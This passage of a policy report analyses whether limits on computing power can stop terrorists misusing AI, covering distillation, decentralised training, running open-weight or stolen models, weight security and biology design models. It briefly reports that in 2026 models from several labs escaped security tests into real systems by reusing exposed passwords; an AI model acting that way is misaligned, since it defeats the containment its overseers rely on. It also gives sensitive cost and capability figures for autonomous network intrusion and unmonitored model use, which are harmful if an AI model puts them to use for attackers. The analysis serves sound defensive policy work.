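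The compute for distillation can be quite cheap. Generating a billion tokens of answers with a 70-billion-parameter teacher model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $2,400 of chip time even at a tenth of normal efficiency. Training a 7-billion-parameter student model on those answers costs less than $100. These estimates don't measure how good the student would be, and they assume it can already process language, which normally means starting from somebody else's open-weight model. Distillation of this kind would then depend on two expensive models, the teacher and the one the student is built from.

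Distillation also depends on what the teacher will answer. A hosted teacher may refuse dangerous questions, and the company running it can notice a customer who sends millions of requests and close the account. Neither obstacle applies to an open-weight teacher, but a group that has one may not need a student unless it wants a model that runs on smaller hardware.

Controls on training compute barely affect either route. Rahman describes an unusually strict proposed international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the Covenant model used less than a tenth of the fine-tuning limit.

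### How scattered machines train one model

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs a job across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Leading developers do this to get around local shortages of electricity. In decentralised training, many contributors supply their own machines and no central body coordinates them. This appeals to people who want AI that no single company owns, though no project had become fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

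Both have to solve a communication problem. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and calculates how to adjust the weights. All the machines then exchange their adjustments before any continues. This is practical over the very fast cables in a data centre, but not over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, whose training took about 235,000 exchanges. At a typical home upload speed, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

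The solution is to exchange updates rarely. In a method called DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, every machine starts with the same weights and trains alone for up to 500 steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved and sends only that total change to the others. In the simplest version, all the machines then apply the average:

new shared weights = old shared weights + average change

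With 500 steps between exchanges, the machines send a five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step. They can also compress what they send, for instance by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. In the Covenant run, each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by Prime Intellect, they were busy 82 per cent of the time.

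Scattered machines can train a model less efficiently than a central cluster even when their chips stay busy. While the machines train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and an average of those copies is usually worse than one model trained continuously. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a central cluster to produce an equally good model.

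DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Few volunteers have such equipment. The alternative is to split the model into consecutive stages and give each machine only one, so that smaller chips can take part. Each machine processes its stage and passes the intermediate results to the next.

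In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. They divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run without stopping it.

### The largest public runs

The table below compares the main public runs with the run that trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That run is the largest known to Epoch AI.

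| Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |
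| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 63% as efficient as a central cluster |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 2025 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Central cluster |

The efficiency figures come from the developers and measure different things. Covenant's figure, for example, measures only how little time the chips spent waiting and leaves out any efficiency lost when copies of the model drift apart.

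A large number of parameters doesn't necessarily make a model capable, either. Orion-100B is the largest model in the table, but its developers stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to produce a useful model. The run used 48 rented chips at about $1.25 an hour each, so the lone individual could have paid for it. Cruz presents the run as a test of whether the system works, and the test succeeded.

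Covenant-72B is the best evidence that scattered machines can produce a competent model. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. Newer data and methods may have helped it, so the comparison can't show how much training on scattered machines reduced its ability. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

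Having enough compute doesn't guarantee a capable model. Consilience used well over half as much compute as Covenant-72B, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25. A covert group short of skilled staff (see Section 2) would be more likely to fail.

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. Decentralised runs would catch up in another five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubted. A project as big as Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could manage about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's,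 worth about $30 billion, could support a run well beyond today's frontier, although Bitcoin, unlike Folding@home, pays its participants.

Epoch AI concluded that decentralised projects probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade, and their training compute has grown more slowly in 2026 than it did before. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, and the two later runs in the table were much smaller.

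### What is left for inspectors to find

Scattered training weakens the argument in Section 1 that computing power is easy to detect, because a graphics card in somebody's home needs no special building or power line. Kryś and colleagues also expect scattered training to make structuring (dividing a job among cloud accounts, see Section 6) easier, because the parts no longer need fast connections between them. They don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

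The EU threshold counts the total operations in a training run wherever the chips are, so scattering a run above 10²⁵ FLOP would not change the developer's legal duties. But regulators would no longer have a large building that might alert them to the run. Rahman concludes from simulations that scattered training could cross every existing compute threshold, though at a higher cost, and that chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are stronger answers than watching internet traffic. The simulations extrapolate a long way from small experiments.

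Chip registers and export controls keep much of their value when chips are scattered, because training a model this way takes more compute than training it in a central cluster. Copies of the model drift apart and connections are slow, so the developer must obtain more chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could also give more weight to memory speed and networking equipment, which affect how useful a chip is for large-scale training.

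The Pluralis run gives a rough idea of how many machines a hidden project would need. Its 330 contributors performed 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days. At the same output per contributor, and ignoring the extra losses in a bigger network, larger runs in the same time would need:

| Target | Training compute | Contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 6,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 250,000 |
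| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 6.4 million |

A terrorist group could not recruit thousands of strangers without attracting attention. Existing projects found contributors by advertising. Pluralis put its progress on a public dashboard. Covenant coordinated and rewarded participants through a public blockchain, where researchers later counted at least 70 participants. A covert project would have to mislead its volunteers about its purpose, and any of them might be an informer.

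Joining someone else's training run would achieve little. Covenant's developers published the finished weights, so anyone can have the model without contributing to it. In the Agora system, no participant ever holds the complete weights, so an infiltrator with one machine would have only a fragment of them.

The small group could use its own chips, but it would have little reason to scatter them. The 120 or so that it could rent for a month already fall below every threshold in Sections 5 and 6, and scattering them would make training less efficient. The wealthy organisation from Section 1 has more reason to scatter its chips. Its $100 million budget could buy 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, which would draw about five megawatts in one place and might attract inspectors. But dividing the cluster among many sites would involve more landlords, suppliers and technicians, any of whom could reveal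 the project. Aum Shinrikyo, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, might have managed this for a while, since it owned compounds and businesses and already bought supplies through front companies.

Scattered chips could cause more trouble when they are used to run a model than when they are used to train it. Running a large model for many users usually takes a cluster of specialised chips, so the authorities have a provider to contact and a machine to switch off. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate among themselves, might have no such point of control.

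Governments could respond by extending their controls to smaller machines. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that unmonitored chips become a danger if algorithms keep improving. Possible measures they list include limiting sales of gaming cards, monitoring some home hardware and banning certain research into better algorithms. They rate the readiness of technology for monitoring consumer hardware as "low", meaning that nobody has a working prototype. They hope governments can leave home computers alone, but say this may not be possible if dangerous models have already spread or if training one comes to need very little compute.

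## Running released or stolen models on ordinary hardware

A group that obtains a finished model's weights can skip training, so limits on training don't stop it. It still needs hardware to run the model, but one gaming card can run a fairly capable model, and a single rented server can run some of the largest published ones. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Scarce chips can still limit how much a group uses a model, which would constrain a long hacking campaign but not someone who wants one good plan.

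Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training from restrictions on inference and on adapting finished models. They write that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to concentrate on restricting inference. They warn that rules made this late would be much more invasive and might not be possible.

### How much memory a model needs

In Section 2's example, a 70-billion-parameter model could answer a unit's 1,000 daily questions in minutes of chip time. Memory is usually the harder requirement, because the hardware has to hold all the weights while it works:

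memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Anyone with the weights can round the numbers to eight or four bits, a step called quantization. Rounding to four bits usually loses some accuracy, but each parameter then takes only half a byte.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
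|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two gaming cards or one data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |

These figures are minimums because the hardware also needs memory for the text of each conversation, and long or simultaneous conversations need more. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB, so a 30-billion-parameter model leaves 17 GB free. The eight-chip server has 640 GB, so a trillion-parameter model leaves 140 GB free. The Chinese company Moonshot published a model of about that size, Kimi K2, in 2025. A model twice as large would need a second server.

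Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. One version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but each token takes about a tenth of the calculation it would take if the model used all its parameters, so the model runs faster on modest hardware.

### What each actor could run

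Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025. At Section 4's price of $25,000 a chip, the eight chips for a large server cost $200,000. Renting them at Section 2's price of $2.50 an hour each costs $20 an hour. The three actors could therefore afford:

| Actor | To run a 30-billion-parameter model | To buy chips for a trillion-parameter model | To rent chips for a trillion-parameter model |
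|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual, $5,000 | One gaming computer | Nothing | One server for ten days |
| Small group, $500,000 | Up to 200 gaming cards | Two servers | One server for almost three years |
| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | Up to 40,000 gaming cards | 500 servers | About 570 servers for a year |

Prices change, and the table leaves out electricity and most other equipment. But even if gaming cards cost $4,000, the individual could still buy one, and someone who only wants to ask a model questions could ask many in ten days on a rented server.

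A group could also avoid renting chips by paying one of the many companies that host open-weight models and charge by the token. These companies can monitor their customers, as chatbot companies can. Someone who runs a model on a home computer avoids both this monitoring and the identity checks in Section 6. There is still no clear public case of a terrorist group doing this (see Section 2).

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

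The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. The tests included 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need over ten years' experience. They also included simulated networks that a model had to break into through a long series of steps.

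GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the institute had measured for models published between January and September 2025.

The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the main simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The institute also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

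Epoch AI found a similar gap in general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average in its index, which combines many tests. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the difference in ability.

Both measurements start when a company releases a closed model. If the company first keeps the model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, defenders with early access have longer to prepare. The gap could also widen. In April 2026, Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the institute can't predict from its comparison how quickly open-weight developers will match them.

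### From the frontier to one gaming card

A model that fits on a single graphics card is smaller and usually weaker than the best open-weight models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

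That measurement is now over a year old. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the gap in practical use may be somewhat longer.

A more recent forecast suggests the lag could be much longer for some abilities. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, a model on a single card would then be about two years behind. This is one practitioner's guess, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's finding. Epoch AI's tests mostly consist of single questions, whereas breaking into a network takes many steps, and small models may be worse at keeping track of them.

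Even two years is short compared with the time a group would need to train such a model itself. The table below takes the training times from Section 7, at the middle rate of progress and for a capability that costs $100 million to train today:

| Actor | Wait before it could train the model | Wait before it could run a published equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, $500,000 | 3.7 years | 4 to 7 months |
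| Lone individual, $5,000 | 7.0 years | 6 months to 2 years on a gaming card |

The right-hand column depends on somebody publishing an equivalent model. For as long as nobody does, a control on training keeps its force.

### A simulated company network, broken into for $168

Some dangerous tasks already need very little inference. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The network imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none.

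Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

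Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions were easier than in a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who had already broken in would, although they had no passwords.

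The models had no internet access, which made the test harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. The results are good evidence that a model can find its own way through a well-designed network, but they don't show whether it could stay hidden or cause lasting damage in a live one.

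GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, so nobody can lawfully download it. OpenAI offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, and monitors them. A terrorist group would have to get past those checks, steal the weights or wait for an open-weight equivalent. OpenAI launched the model in November 2026, so if open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an equivalent would appear between March and June 2027.

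At $2.50 an hour, $168 pays for 67 chip-hours, or about eight hours on an eight-chip server. This is only a rough estimate of the hardware needed, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size and its prices cover more than chip time. The cost is likely to fall. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that continued, a $168 attack would cost less than $17 in two years.

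Open-weight models are already cheap to run. In an older and easier simulated network, the AI Security Institute allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempted attack. At the companies' advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the attack's 32 steps.

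### When scarce chips still limit the harm

Even if a group has the weights, the amount of hardware it can afford limits how often and how fast it can use them. For each token a model writes, a chip has to read all the parameters in use from its memory. This gives a rough upper limit on speed for a single conversation:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the parameters in use

An RTX 5090 graphics card can read about 1,800 GB a second from its memory. If a model uses all of its 30 billion parameters for each token, at four bits each, the card has to read 15 GB per token, so it can write at most 120 tokens a second. At that speed, it could finish a detailed plan of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, in under a minute and a half. Writing 100 million tokens one after another would take nearly ten days.

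This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of long tasks. Many of the tokens in a hacking attempt are text that the model reads, and models read faster than they write. A server can also run many conversations at once from a single copy of the weights, so a group with one server can work on several tasks at the same time.

A shortage of computing power can also reduce the quality of an attack. When the AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos in April 2026, the model's performance kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and the institute expected further gains beyond that. A group that can't afford long attempts may therefore achieve less than a richer group using the same model.

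The budget matters most to an attacker who needs many attempts:

expected successes = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose an open-weight model matched GPT-6.2 Astra in capability and cost, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded against real companies. The 1 per cent figure is invented, because nobody has published a success rate against networks with active defenders.

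| Actor | Attempts at $168 each | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual, $5,000 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Small group, $500,000 | About 3,000 | 30 |
| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | About 600,000 | 6,000 |

Keeping computing power scarce has a real benefit, because it makes the difference between 0.3 and 6,000 expected successes. That is less reassuring if one success is enough, since the individual would still have about a one in four chance of getting at least one.

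Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that skilled hackers have been scarce, so they have concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against many. AI could tailor attacks to thousands of systems that were never worth a person's time. Because each attempt would cost little, the attacker could profit even if most failed.

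Their example is a criminal who wants money and doesn't care who pays. A terrorist group might instead want to disable one particular power company. If its first ten attempts fail for the same reason, the next ninety may well fail too, and each one gives the defenders another chance to notice. More attempts may therefore help less against an alert target than the table suggests.

Defenders can use the same models to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, as several companies did with Mythos (see Section 3), and they usually have far more computing power. Zhuo and colleagues also want defenders to build their own attacking systems, confined to closely audited test networks, to learn how attackers are likely to behave.

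But extra chips don't guarantee better defence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers had released fixes at record rates over the summer, and by September attacks had not risen comparably.

But in November the centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available to use with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Defenders' larger supply of chips does not help an organisation that hasn't dealt with weaknesses it could already have known about.

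Limits on computing power help most against a sustained cyber campaign, in which attackers have to search many systems and adapt as defenders respond. They could also slow other high-volume work, such as running thousands of conversations with potential recruits. They do almost nothing to stop a person who wants one plan or an answer to one technical question, because that may take only a few minutes of computing. Once the person has the answer, defenders can't take it back, however many copies of a model they run.

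### Stolen weights

Stealing a model could spare a group the wait for an open-weight equivalent, and the best-known leak shows that theft may take little hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall them all, and within another week or so a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

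LLaMA was not a frontier model, and Meta had shared it with many people outside the company. Developers guard their best closed models more closely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Typical resources for one operation |
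|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal hacking group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

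RAND places well-funded terrorist organisations among the attackers that level 3 should stop. The lone individual with $5,000 would probably fail against level 2, and the small group's $500,000 is within the budget of the attackers that level 3 should stop. The organisation with $100 million has more money than the state agency that level 4 should stop, but it probably lacks the agency's trained staff and existing equipment, so it might do better to bribe an employee.

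In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection, roughly at RAND's level 3, for the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic designed it to stop terrorist organisations and criminal hackers, but not sophisticated insiders or determined state attackers. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so this can give a company time to notice a theft. At one megabit a second, a 500 GB file would take 46 days to copy.

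Outsiders cannot easily judge how well such measures work. Martin's September article reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of security tests and into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about how well weights are protected, but they suggest that even leading companies have trouble enforcing boundaries around their most capable systems.

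RAND's budgets may also become outdated. RAND assumes that an attack on a well-protected company needs skilled people for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra got through a carefully designed network for $168. A small group with a model like that might be able to attempt thefts that used to require a larger team. Companies could use the same model to test their defences first.

### What governments can still restrict

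Barnett and colleagues consider weight security and limits on open release essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI. They rate how ready each measure is technically:

| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Giving only selected users access to a model | High |
| Limiting the release of open weights | High |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium |
| Making models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
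| Making models that nobody can adapt to dangerous uses | Low |

The last two measures would matter most after a leak. If a model ran only on approved chips, as with the encrypted weights in Section 5, hardware controls would also cover inference. Nobody has a working prototype of either measure, so for now the practical choices are to keep dangerous models closed and guard them well.

Limiting releases is technically easy because the developer only has to withhold the weights, but it disadvantages lawful users. The AI Security Institute notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a task, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Researchers, including the institute's own, also need access to weights for some safety work.

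Nobody can recall published weights (see Section 3), and the institute adds that people who have them can often easily remove the model's safety training. Governments would have to act before publication to prevent this, and in many cases the Chinese government would have to be the one to act. Both open-weight models in the institute's comparison came from Chinese developers, so a limit on American companies alone would not have stopped either release.

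## Biology models that need little computing

Some AI models work with DNA and proteins instead of language, and most of them take far less computing to train than a leading chatbot. The small group from Section 1 could rent enough chips to train a fairly advanced one, and it could download some of the best for free. Limits on computing power are therefore particularly ineffective for these models. An attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work and might need to buy synthetic DNA. Governments can check those purchases more directly than they can check how chips are used.

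### Models that learn from sequences

A chatbot learns mostly from text, so it can explain laboratory work and suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design model learns from the DNA and protein sequences of living things. Researchers write these sequences as strings of letters, with each letter standing for one unit of the chain, a nucleotide in DNA or an amino acid in a protein. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a biological design model. The developer hides some of the letters in each of millions of sequences, has the model predict them from the rest, and adjusts the model to reduce its errors.

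The trained model can score how plausible a sequence is. If a mutation makes a protein's sequence much less plausible, it probably also makes the protein work less well. Some models can write new sequences, and specialised ones such as AlphaFold predict a protein's shape.

These outputs don't include instructions for making anything. A novice would struggle to know what to ask for, and Cai and colleagues warn that even researchers often can't tell when to trust the answers. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants worried that chatbots reduce the expertise many people would need, while others thought design tools could let skilled people do things they currently can't. The danger from chatbots is more relevant to most terrorist groups.

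AI agents may combine the two dangers. An agent can turn a request in ordinary language into a series of steps and run a biology model as one of them. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, found that better coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology. But current agents still often fail at realistic analysis, according to evaluations that Cai and colleagues cite.

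### A threshold a thousand times lower

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government how they protected them, tested them for dangerous abilities and managed their risks.

A single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed every biology model, because the largest at the time had used less than a hundredth of that. Officials might care about such small models because some could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

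At the chip price and speed assumed in Section 2, 10²³ FLOP takes roughly 100 chips for a month and costs about $174,000. The small group could afford that, but the training thresholds in Sections 1, 5 and 6 are far beyond its budget. Like the general threshold, however, the 10²³ FLOP threshold relied on developers to report themselves, and the planned reports from compute providers (Section 6) started at 10²⁶ FLOP.

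Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined which models the threshold covered in early 2024. Among nearly a hundred models, it identified one clearly above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose training had used six times the threshold amount of computing. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained it in the first half of 2023, before the order was issued, and the US government had little power to make them report it. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

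The biology rule also left a gap because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could include every known protein sequence in a large language model's training data and stay outside the rule, because most of the data would still be text. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a science model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, partly on protein and gene databases.

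President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. A month later the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model trained with more than 20 times as much computing power as the old reporting threshold. Evo 2 is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which in any case applies to general-purpose models. American policy has since dealt more directly with synthetic DNA than with computing power. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on biological research that directed agencies to revise or replace the rules on buying synthetic DNA, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

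### What the leading models cost to train

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, compare the training compute of several biology models. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* gives the figure for a newer protein model, and *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives one for AMPLIFY, a much smaller model. The last column applies Section 2's price of $2.50 per chip-hour:

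| Model | Year | Training compute | Multiple of 10²³ FLOP | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 2025 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22.5 | $3.9 million |
| ESM3 98B | 2024 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10.7 | $1.9 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 | $1.0 million |
| ESMC 6B | 2024 | 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 | $410,000 |
| Evo 1 7B | 2024 | 1.26 × 10²² FLOP | 0.13 | $22,000 |
| AMPLIFY-120M | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.016 | $2,800 |

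These cost estimates are probably too low. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the high millions of dollars. That analysis covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some from 2026. Few have compute estimates, but the largest biology training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier language models.

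At the table's prices, the small group could only just afford to train ESMC 6B, and the lone individual could afford to train AMPLIFY. The small group can already use Evo 2 without training it, because the Arc Institute published the weights, the code and the training data. The smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each and would fit on one gaming card. At the middle rate of progress in Section 7, which is based mainly on language models, the group could afford to train Evo 2 itself in about a year and a half.

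### Compute, data or method

A compute threshold makes sense if more computing reliably produces a more dangerous model. There is some evidence for this in biology. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed a smaller protein model from Meta on most tests. In *ESM Cambrian*, the company EvolutionaryScale says that increasing data and training compute gave "dramatic performance improvements" over an earlier family of models. But the company was describing its own product, and it increased data and compute together, so the comparison can't show how much the compute contributed.

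Other evidence suggests that better data and methods can reduce the need for computing power. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which are still extremely good at their particular jobs. *ProtModernBERT* estimates that one small protein model took about a sixth as much compute as an older one, ProtBERT, and attributes the saving to better data selection and training methods. Cai and colleagues conclude that larger biology models aren't consistently better and that new kinds of data may matter more than size.

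Biology models have less data to train on than language models do. ESM3 was trained on 771 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as the language model Llama 3, and many biological sequences are near-copies of one another. The choice of sequences also matters. Evo 2's developers got poor results when they trained on raw genomes from complex organisms, so they gave more weight to the stretches in and around genes.

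Epoch AI concludes that progress in biology models seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and suspects that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. A compute threshold may therefore pick out the wrong models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database were built from somebody else's finished model, which takes much less compute (see Section 7).

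### Withholding data on dangerous viruses

Evo 2 is the clearest case of data mattering more than compute. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. In tests, the model predicted these viruses' sequences badly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. When testers tried to get it to produce proteins from dangerous human viruses, the results were effectively random.

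The biology model with the most compute in the table was therefore close to useless for one of the most worrying tasks. A much smaller model with the right data might have done better, in which case a compute threshold would have ranked the model less capable at this task as the greater risk.

EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the small open version of ESM3. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data on viruses and on some organisms that appear on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

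Withholding data from a model's training is more robust than teaching a chatbot to refuse, because the model never learns the material. But Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training on a specific task may get around it. Someone would need suitable data and the skill to use them, both harder to obtain than the computing power. Developers can't stop others from training on public data, so some researchers also want to limit access to the most sensitive biological data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra of RAND is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' private ones.

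Few developers take any such precaution. In Epoch AI's database, 3.2 per cent of models have a documented safeguard, and more than half of those are frontier language models. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 13 of the 57 leading biology tools they assessed "Red", their category for high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

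### Trials with novices

A design model is of little use to a group that can't carry out the design, so it matters more whether chatbots can supply the missing skill. Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different conclusions about this, largely because one took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

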